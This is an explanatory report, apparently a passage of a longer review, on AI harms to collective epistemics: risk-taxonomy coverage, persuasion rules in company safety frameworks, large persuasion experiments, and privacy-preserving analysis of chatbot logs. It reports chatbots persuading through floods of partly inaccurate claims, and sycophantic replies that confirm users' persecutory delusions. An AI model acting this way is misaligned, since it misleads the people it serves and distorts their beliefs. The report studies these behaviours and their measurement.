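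When the repository's researchers tried this scheme on their first 100 risks, the risks that didn't fit were most often failures and security flaws of AI systems themselves, so they added a seventh domain for system safety. Weidinger and colleagues had left out these topics, which are roughly the ones the technical agendas of 2016 and 2021 put first. The researchers also gave shared reasoning its own heading, "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality".

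### What the documents mention

The table gives the share of documents that mention each domain or subdomain at least once, and the share of all risks in the database that fall under it.

| Domain or subdomain | Documents, 2024 edition | Documents, 2026 edition | Risks, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misinformation (domain 3)** | 44% | 47% | 5% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 39% | 37% | 3% |
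| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem | 12% | 16% | 1% |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 41% | 51% | 6% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 34% | 37% | 5% |
| **Human-computer interaction (domain 5)** | 41% | 52% | 7% |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 24% | 33% | 4% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 27% | 34% | 3% |
| **AI system safety (domain 7)** | 76% | 78% | 26% |

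Coverage rose in almost every row, most of all for human-computer interaction. This does not show that authors' interests changed, because the team did not repeat its database search. The 31 new documents came from experts, authors and a public suggestion form, and eight of them, including Clarke and Whittlestone's survey, date from 2023 or earlier.

Sorting the documents by publication date is a better test. Human-computer interaction appears in 19 of the 41 usable documents from 2023 or earlier (46 per cent) and in 19 of the 31 from 2024 and 2025 (61 per cent). Pollution of the information ecosystem appears in 7 of the older documents (17 per cent) and 5 of the newer ones (16 per cent). Later authors seem to have thought more about people who depend on AI, but the proportion who mention shared knowledge has hardly changed. The numbers are small enough that two or three documents could change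 this conclusion.

The twelve documents that mention it include Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of hazards, a British government paper and a framework from a Chinese standards committee.

### One harm under eight headings

Many risks belong in more than one subdomain, but the coders put each one only in the subdomain they judged most relevant. This scatters harm to collective epistemics across the database. Take the town that is about to vote on its speed limit, and suppose that eight taxonomies each describe what an AI assistant might do to the debate. By the repository's definitions, a coder would probably file them like this:

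| The risk as an author might describe it | Likely subdomain |
|---|---|
| The assistant gives residents wrong figures about road injuries | 3.1 False or misleading information |
| Residents receive such different stories that they no longer agree on what has happened | 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem |
| A motoring lobby uses the assistant to flood the town with propaganda | 4.1 Disinformation and influence at scale |
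| A developer who would profit from faster roads uses it to work on one councillor | 4.3 Targeted manipulation |
| Residents trust the assistant and stop checking its claims | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Residents let the assistant decide how they vote | 5.2 Loss of human agency |
| Articles and letters about the vote all start to sound the same | 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
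| The assistant is persuasive enough to talk people into irrational beliefs | 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities |

Counting only subdomain 3.2 would miss the other seven relevant subdomains, but counting all eight would include other risks, since 4.1 also covers surveillance and 7.2 also covers help with weapons. At least one of the eight appears in 63 of the 72 documents with codable risks (88 per cent). The share of documents that mention some harm to collective epistemics is therefore probably well above 16 per cent and below 88 per cent, which is only a very rough estimate.

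Even the higher figure misses some cases. TASRA is among the nine documents that appear under none of the eight headings, although its stories of the advice bot and the email helper are about how AI affects people's thinking. The coders filed its risks under weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. *The AI risk repository* cites TASRA on misinformation under competitive dynamics, as an example of what profit-seeking companies may allow, and on addictive products under robustness, as the result of a design oversight. Both choices are reasonable readings of a taxonomy that sorts risks by accountability, but as a result, a search for effects on human reasoning would not find one of the documents most concerned with them.

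The opening case of the 101 citizens is even harder to place. Their adviser is usually right, so "false or misleading information" describes the case poorly. Subdomain 3.2 covers personalised misinformation and "filter bubbles", in which people see only what matches their existing beliefs and their views diverge, whereas the citizens all make the same mistakes. The definition of subdomain 6.3 mentions homogenisation, but it means sameness of cultural experience. A coder might choose overreliance, which covers people harmed by trusting a system too much, even though trusting the adviser makes each citizen right more often.

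### Causes under "Other"

The repository's causal taxonomy has some of the difficulty that Critch and Russell saw in Yampolskiy's, which assumes that a system's creators share a single intention. The first working version had separate codes for risks with more than one kind of cause and for risks that arise from the surroundings without anyone intending them. The coders later reduced each question to two main answers, because these fitted most risks, and moved everything else into "Other".

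This works well for some subdomains. The database attributes 87 per cent of the risks under false information to an AI system, and 81 per cent of those under fraud and manipulation to humans. But it attributes 41 per cent of the risks under pollution of the information ecosystem to "Other", the largest group, and lists the intent of 59 per cent as "Other". For loss of human agency, the figures are 50 and 48 per cent, compared with 20 and 30 per cent across the whole database.

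The "Other" category includes risks described too vaguely to code, so a high share could mean either that no single actor causes these diffuse harms or that the people who wrote the lists had not worked out the causes. The figures for the information ecosystem also rest on only about 20 entries. The researchers acknowledge that choosing between humans and AI simplifies risks that arise from the interaction of the two.

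### What a mention is worth

Two people screened the documents, but only one coded each risk, discussing it with the team when necessary. Nobody has tested whether outside coders would make the same choices. The team left 219 of the 1,725 risks out of the domain taxonomy.

The researchers wanted broad lists, so they excluded taxonomies devoted to a single kind of risk. They would leave out a detailed taxonomy of AI persuasion but include a general list with one sentence on persuasion. The same rule excludes specialised work on other risks, such as attacks on AI systems, so it does not necessarily make collective epistemics look neglected by comparison. The researchers also seem to have applied the rule loosely, since two of the later additions, one on harm to animals and one on interactions between AI agents, each appear under a single subdomain.

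The report on interacting agents added a 24th subdomain to the repository, for multi-agent risks, which covers AI agents that may be safe individually but dangerous together. The repository has no matching subdomain for conversations with human users that are harmless individually but may cause harm collectively.

The counts also don't measure how severe or likely each risk is, which the researchers say they did not try to assess, or how widely each document is read. The three most cited documents in the collection are the two by Weidinger and colleagues and a 2023 article on generative AI by Nah and colleagues. All three cover both misinformation and human-computer interaction, so these domains would look less neglected if the counts gave more weight to widely read documents.

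### Systemic risks and government documents

Collective epistemics is more prominent in a taxonomy that starts from society as a whole. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) adopted the European Union's definition of systemic risk, which they took to mean large-scale threats to societies or economies. They found 1,781 documents, kept 86 and drew up 13 categories of risk. One category, "Information", covers large-scale influence on communication and on "epistemic processes more generally", and another covers the erosion of democratic processes and public trust.

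Uuk and colleagues also drew up a separate list of 50 sources of risk, which makes the adviser much easier to describe. The harm belongs under "Information". Its sources would include automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), algorithmic monoculture (the dominance of a few models, which leaves too little variety if those models fail), and the difficulty of perceiving and measuring subtle or slow harm. They do not connect the two lists, so readers have to work out which sources lead to which risks.

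Uuk and colleagues concluded that systemic risks are usually cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden accident, and that assessing them needs rigorous society-level methods, which they did not propose. They compiled their list of risks from a rapid first reading of 86 documents, without judging whether the risks were plausible or counting how many documents mentioned each one. The list is also not independent of the AI Risk Repository, since Uuk and Slattery worked on both.

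Government documents emphasise different risks. MIT used a language model to rate about 1,000 of them against the repository's subdomains, drawing on AGORA, a collection kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. The five most common subdomains were security flaws, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. The five least common included multi-agent risks, the concentration of power and the devaluation of human effort, which covers cultural homogenisation. Misinformation, overreliance and loss of agency ranked between the two groups.

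Most of the documents are American federal proposals in English, so the ranking does not represent laws worldwide. The model also tended to classify a text as covering a risk when it merely used the language of governance. Such language is very common in AI laws, which may be one reason governance failure ranks so high.

### From a heading to a test

Many general taxonomies cover harms to collective epistemics. About half mention disinformation and influence at scale, a third mention overreliance, and a third mention loss of agency. *The AI risk repository* argues that naming risks in this way encourages research. For example, it says that awareness of discrimination led to work on fairer machine learning, and that understanding misalignment drives research on alignment and on testing advanced models.

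The same step is much less common for collective epistemics, and the repository's documents give some evidence of this. Four of them introduce ready-made safety tests for language models. Two are versions of a benchmark from the industry body MLCommons, and two are tests from Tsinghua University in Beijing. All four cover false or misleading information, one covers overreliance, and none covers pollution of the information ecosystem or loss of human agency. Those subjects appear in general discussions of what evaluators should examine, such as the three-layer framework that Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2023.

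Four tests from two organisations are a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect from tests that grade one answer at a time. The repository's researchers recommend that companies use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a new design. A reviewer could choose among several benchmarks for subdomain 3.1 and have a result the same day, but would find no test for 3.2, only a definition and a list of documents that share the concern.

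## Persuasion in experiments and safety frameworks, 2023–2026

Unlike most threats to collective epistemics, persuasion has been written into AI companies' safety rules and measured in large experiments. Researchers can study it with their usual methods, by comparing people's opinions before and after one conversation. Estimating AI's influence on a whole public from such comparisons is much harder, and companies have disagreed about whether their safety rules should cover persuasion.

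### OpenAI's rules on persuasion, 2023–2025

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast, and the main worry was that a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill with almost no effort.

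OpenAI set four levels of persuasive ability and tied each to a rule. The rule that applied to a model depended on its level after OpenAI had added safeguards.

| Level | What the model can produce | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | Content about as persuasive as typical human work, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a random person | OpenAI may release it |
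| High | Content about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | OpenAI may not develop it further |

OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative, and the upper two for persuasion would have been hard to test. Researchers can compare a model with an ordinary person by giving both the same task. But a country-wide change agent, presumably someone like the leader of a national movement, also depends on followers, publicity and a reputation. An experiment in which a chatbot talks to one stranger can't reproduce these.

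OpenAI removed persuasion from the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is dated 15 April 2025. A tracked category now had to involve a risk that met five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
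- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm immediately, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without specifying which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". Fortune (2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion before release, and would instead restrict their use in political campaigns and lobbying and watch for violations afterwards. OpenAI also promised to keep studying models' persuasive abilities and investigating influence operations.

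In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi finds only one technical ground for leaving persuasion out, the last criterion. He partly accepts it, because a company has less reason to prepare for a harm that people can deal with after it begins, but he objects that persuasion could be impossible to stop or undo once it starts. The severity criterion might also exclude persuasion, since persuasion could swing an election without killing anyone or costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

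Both criteria suit harm that happens in a single event. Diffuse harm is rarely instantaneous, and by the time anyone can prove it is irremediable, it is too late to prepare. OpenAI's point about society-level solutions is stronger, because testing a model cannot repair an electoral law or a newspaper. But the people working on those solutions would still want to know how persuasive the next model will be, and they will find out later if nobody measures this before release.

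### Harmful manipulation in the rules of 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the third version of its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented this version as an expansion of the risks the company covers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes harmful manipulation, alongside cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Companies that follow the code define tiers of model capability for each risk and describe the safeguards they will apply at each tier.

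OpenAI then addressed the subject again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the European code and a Californian law. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of its key risk categories. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI thus assesses manipulation under its regulatory framework but does not track it among the severe risks it selected by its own criteria.

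OpenAI's treatment of persuasion could still change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra had neared the critical level for cyber attacks. The changes listed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* concern monitoring, security and alignment, not persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

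The new name also narrows the subject. Persuasion changes beliefs or actions through communication, while manipulation does so by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning. A chatbot that persuades people with sound evidence is not manipulating them, so a rule on harmful manipulation should not cover it. It is harder to classify a chatbot that persuades people by making more claims than they can check, and the largest experiments have found chatbots that come close to doing this.

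### Reading a shift on an attitude scale

Most of these experiments ask people how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposed policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers report the difference in average agreement between the persuaded group and a control group. They give this difference in "percentage points", so readers can easily mistake a 13-point shift for 13 per cent of people changing sides.

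How many votes a 13-point shift in opinion changes depends on where people started. Suppose 1,000 voters have views spread evenly from 0 to 100 and vote yes if they are above 50. If a conversation moves each of them up by 13 points, the 130 who started between 37 and 50 switch to yes, which raises the yes vote from 500 to 630, a gain of 13 per cent of the vote. But if the 500 opponents had all started below 30, the same shift would not have changed any votes.

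An average also does not show how much the change varied between people. A shift of 13 points could mean that everyone became 13 points more favourable, or that 260 of the 1,000 people became 50 points more favourable and the rest did not change.

### What the experiments found

Early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites two of the later experiments that found AI could change minds. In one, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used chatbot conversations to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories and followed the participants for two months. In the other, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) shifted voters' preferences through dialogues with AI.

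*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study of what makes such conversations persuasive, with 76,977 British adults across three experiments. The study later appeared in *Science*, but the figures here come from the preprint. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

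Dialogue was more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

In the 2025 experiments, giving the models personal information, such as a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, added only 0.43 points of persuasion on average, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each individual. Larger models were more persuasive, but training with ten times as much computation added only about 1.6 points. The number of factual claims mattered more, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The researchers did not assign the number of claims directly, so this relationship may not be causal, but it appeared across many different versions of the AI.

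The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals without being told whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research.

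| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved opinion and what the AI would have written instead. After coaching, they made more claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive. The AI's 4.1-point lead comes from a comparison within this second experiment. Measured the same way, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points.

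Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, which fits the association found in 2025.

Survey answers don't require people to give anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. However, the canvassers had to work in writing and might do better face to face. All the persuaders were also strangers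 to the participants, so the results provide little evidence about how persuasive a friend or a family doctor would be.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies rated their opinions a second time, typically ten months after the conversation. In this group the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Participants who had been asked for donations were given another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

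In the evenly spread electorate, about 129 of the 1,000 voters would have changed sides shortly after the conversation, but only about 19 would still be on the other side ten months later. Such conversations could decide a close vote if everybody had one shortly before it, or even several months before.

### The cost in accuracy

If AI persuades by supplying accurate information, it could leave citizens better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments and rated 81 per cent of them as accurate. They mostly used an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals on a sample.

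The researchers estimated that a version combining the most persuasive features would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent would be inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent for the average version. Because the more persuasive version would also make more claims, a listener would hear between six and seven inaccurate ones per conversation instead of about one.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The two versions were probably the same size, so the difference came from later training.

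The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods look like a by-product of making many claims quickly. A campaign would therefore gain nothing from asking its chatbot to lie, but it would also have little commercial reason to correct the errors.

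Participants in the 2026 experiments apparently could not tell how accurate their AI partner was. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

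The distinction between persuasion and manipulation is hard to apply here. The AI gives reasons, as an honest advocate should, but it gives them in long, instant replies to people who cannot tell which are true. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this may leave people less opportunity to evaluate and answer them. A regulator could reasonably call it persuasion if the claims were accurate, and manipulation if the developer knew that many were false.

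### Scarce attention

Laboratory effects may overstate AI's influence in ordinary life because participants had agreed to take part in a survey for pay. A voter can delete a campaign's message, and one who reads it will usually also hear from the other side, whereas each participant heard from one persuader arguing one position. Hackenburg and colleagues describe attention as a critical bottleneck, since the long, dense conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to get people to have.

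Participants in the 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fixed fee, yet the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. This suggests that people find it fairly engaging to argue about politics with an AI once they have started. It doesn't show that they would start without payment, or continue if something else needed their attention.

Defenders of the laboratory results argue instead that AI no longer has to interrupt people to get their attention, because people choose to consult it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and cite evidence that these conversations can shift users' views. Users of the social network X also call on its chatbot, Grok, during public arguments.

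This answers the point about attention but weakens the link with the experiments. The AI in the experiments was instructed to persuade people, whereas an assistant that someone consults about a tax proposal normally is not. The effect of about 13 points therefore applies to campaign chatbots, which most people will ignore, and the assistants people do consult will probably move them less. It would be a mistake to multiply the campaign chatbots' large effect by the assistants' large audience.

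The two settings could converge if a company had its popular assistant promote a political position, or if a campaign found a way to hold people's attention. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations. In experiments, labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect, so there is only weak evidence that people dismiss arguments they know come from a machine.

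The largest unknown is the effect of repeated conversations. A campaign might get one conversation with a voter, and most of its effect will have faded by the following year, but a person can consult an assistant every day. If repeated conversations keep renewing the effect, the effect of a single session understates AI's influence, but not if people learn to resist or reach a limit. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work, along with how often AI replaces other sources of persuasion. A chatbot that replaces a misleading leaflet could leave a voter better informed even if it makes mistakes.

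### A threshold for one model

On OpenAI's 2023 scale, the models in the 2026 experiments were clearly above "medium" in text conversation, since they beat random members of the public by a wide margin. They were well short of "critical", because more than half of the people who initially opposed a policy were still not convinced after talking to an AI about it. The other 48 per cent ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. Whether OpenAI could have released such a model would have depended on whether it was "high". Deciding that would have required comparing it with a country-wide change agent, and nobody knows how to make that comparison.

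A better definition would not fully solve the problem, because mass persuasion depends on how many people a system reaches as well as on how persuasive it is, and, as with other diffuse harms, a test of one model measures only the second. Suppose that a campaign persuades 2 per cent of voters to talk to a highly persuasive AI, which moves them by a lasting 1.9 points. Average opinion among all voters shifts by about 0.04 points. Now suppose that half of all voters use an assistant with a slight slant, which moves them by half a point. Average opinion shifts by 0.25 points, more than six times as much, although the assistant would look harmless next to the campaign's AI in a persuasion test. (The audience sizes and the effect of the slant are invented.)

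The test score is also less stable than a threshold requires. The same AI's effect fell by 4.2 points when it had to write at human length and speed, so its persuasiveness depends partly on the product built around the model. A rule that covers only the largest companies' newest models would also miss a small, freely available model whose effect rose from about 6 points to 9 with further training, which put it level with the GPT-4o of August 2024.

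A persuasion score also doesn't measure who will use the ability. If both sides in a referendum have equally persuasive AI, their efforts may largely cancel out, and a small charity with a good chatbot could compete with richer rivals. The same score has quite different implications if only one side has the AI, or if the company that supplies both sides decides which positions its models will argue for.

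The strongest reason for caution about a threshold is that persuasive ability can also correct false beliefs. The chatbot that Costello and colleagues used against conspiracy theories had to be persuasive to work. In 2026 Costello and others reported that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. A developer that held back every highly persuasive model would prevent both uses, and would presumably have held back the model that tripled the canvassers' results for Save the Children.

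Developers could instead test how accurate a model remains when it is used to persuade. This suits the methods of technical safety research, and the 2025 experiments give some reason to think it could work. One kind of further training raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without significantly changing how persuasive the models were. High persuasiveness need not mean low accuracy, so developers could require persuasive models to be accurate. Such a test would catch the chatbot that makes six or seven false claims in a conversation, but not the assistant that told a resident five true things about road injuries and left out the two figures that mattered.

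## Studying AI use in aggregate, 2024–2026

Experiments can measure how much a slightly slanted assistant shifts each user's views. To estimate its effect on a whole electorate, researchers also need to know how many people consult it about politics, what they ask and what it tells them. The companies that run the assistants have this information in their conversation logs.

AI companies cannot simply open their chat logs to researchers, because people tell assistants about their health, families and employers. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Clio* that about 10 per cent of raw conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. Deleting names would not solve this, since a question about the debts of "the only bakery on Mill Road" still identifies the baker. Tamkin and colleagues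 add that reading conversations can distress reviewers, that usage data could help competitors, and that no human team could read the millions of messages people send every day.

Aggregate usage analysis is meant to avoid these problems by measuring patterns across many conversations while limiting what anyone learns about a single user.

### One conversation in Clio

Anthropic's Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", has language models read the conversations, so that most analysts see only descriptions of large groups. Suppose that Ruth, who owns the bakery on Mill Road, asks Claude whether the roads have become safer since her town lowered its speed limit. She names the town and mentions that a van hit her son in March. (Ruth and the details of her case are invented.)

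1. **Extracting facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation, such as its language, length or topic. A program counts the messages, and a model summarises Ruth's request under instructions to omit anything private. It writes that the user wants to know whether a lower speed limit has reduced road injuries.
2. **Clustering.** Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. Ruth's summary joins 140 others about traffic rules.
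3. **Checking group sizes.** Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. Ruth's group is large enough, but a group of twelve people from her town would not be.
4. **Describing clusters.** A model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. The title might be "Explain the effects of traffic regulations".
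5. **Auditing privacy.** A model scores each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that contain private information. A description that mentioned a baker on Mill Road would fail.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy so that an analyst can start from a broad category and work down to the cluster about traffic rules.

The analyst would learn how common such questions are and which languages people ask them in. The analyst would not learn whether Claude had given Ruth the five true but misleading facts about road injuries, because the summary covers her request and not the reply. Anthropic could add a facet for the evidence in each reply. But no one could recognise the slant without knowing which town Ruth meant and which figures were missing, and Clio's privacy steps remove such details. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this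 trade-off. The same steps can also hide discussions of public figures and organisations.

### How well Clio works

Anthropic's staff checked each stage by hand, and also tested whether Clio could recover the topics of artificial conversations.

| What they checked | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
| Cluster titles | 183 clusters | 99% accurate for ordinary conversations, 96% for those flagged as harmful |
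| Membership of clusters | 5,904 assignments | About 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong |
| Recovery of ordinary topics | 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 topics | 94% correct, against 5% for guessing |
| Recovery of harmful topics | 19,488 artificial conversations on 18 topics | 84% correct |

Accuracy on the ordinary topics was above 92 per cent in all 15 languages. However, Claude both wrote and sorted the artificial conversations, so real ones may be harder to sort. In the hand checks, summaries of long conversations sometimes left out a topic.

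To test Clio's privacy protections, a model graded material from 5,000 conversations at three stages. The share containing private information fell from about 10 per cent in the raw text to about 1.5 per cent in the summaries, and no final cluster description scored 3 or below for privacy. The grader was right on 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples. But Clio uses the same kind of grader as its last filter, so private information that the grader cannot recognise would pass both the filter and the test.

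Clio can detect patterns that no single conversation reveals. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. For such investigations, authorised staff switch off the minimum group sizes and the audit, and can trace results to individual accounts.

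Anthropic also used Clio to look for misuse by users in conversations about American politics before the 2024 elections. Most of the election-related activity the company removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit. A consistent slant in Claude's own answers would not have broken those rules.

### Differential privacy

Clio's privacy depends on large groups and on models that follow instructions to omit private details. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object in *Urania* that such a method may work with one model and fail with the next. Tamkin and colleagues had themselves written that formal privacy guarantees are difficult for a system that produces rich text descriptions.

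Differential privacy is the best-known formal guarantee. It limits how much any one record can affect what an organisation publishes. Let M be a procedure, with some randomness in it, that turns a collection of conversations into published results. Let x and x′ be two collections that differ by a single conversation. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E:

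Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less one conversation can change the probability of a result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if a description of questions about speed limits has a 10 per cent chance of appearing without Ruth's conversation, it has at most about an 11.1 per cent chance with it. Anyone who reads the description therefore learns very little about whether Ruth asked about speed limits.

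A minimum group size does not provide this protection. Suppose Clio publishes a cluster of 50 conversations but not one of 49, and Ruth's is the fiftieth. Her conversation raises the probability of publication from 0 to 1. The formula then requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, so δ would have to be 1, which guarantees nothing. Somebody who knew about the other 49 could infer from the cluster's publication that a fiftieth person had asked.

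Urania adds random noise to the size of each cluster before comparing it with the minimum. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a preset list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts too. Finally, a model writes the description using only the most frequent keywords. If the list of keywords is safe to publish, this model cannot reveal Ruth's secrets even if it fails to follow its instructions, because it never receives her conversation.

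Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio that they built because Anthropic's implementation was not public. Urania produced meaningful summaries and resisted their privacy attack better. However, its privacy guarantee covers only one conversation, and a regular user may have hundreds. For 100 conversations, the factor e^ε in the guarantee becomes e^(100ε). With ε = 0.1, it rises from about 1.1 to about 22,000, which is too large to meaningfully limit what the results might reveal about the user.

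Neither method fully protects groups. A published summary could reveal something sensitive about a small community without identifying any of its members, a risk Tamkin and colleagues also mention.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Clio to look for conversations that might leave people with less control over their own beliefs and choices. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their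 position.

Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. They also looked for signs that people had actually been disempowered, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
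| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.018% |

The sample contained 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small, cheap model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, which left 110,233. A larger model then rated each on every scale as none, mild, moderate or severe.

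Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis.

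The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those about society and culture or about health. The rate was under 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

The AI distorted reality more often by agreeing with what users already believed than by inventing facts, which was rare. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. The AI treated ordinary events as proof, and the users built further suspicions on its replies. Other researchers have studied this behavior, called sycophancy, in experiments.

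Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues examined the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential increased, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The increase occurred even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in the subjects users discussed cannot fully explain it.

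New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise was gradual, and people may also have become more willing to confide in an AI. The mix of rated conversations could have changed too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations show a worrying pattern and 500 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100, the share of worrying conversations rises from 5 to 8.3 per cent, although their number has not changed.

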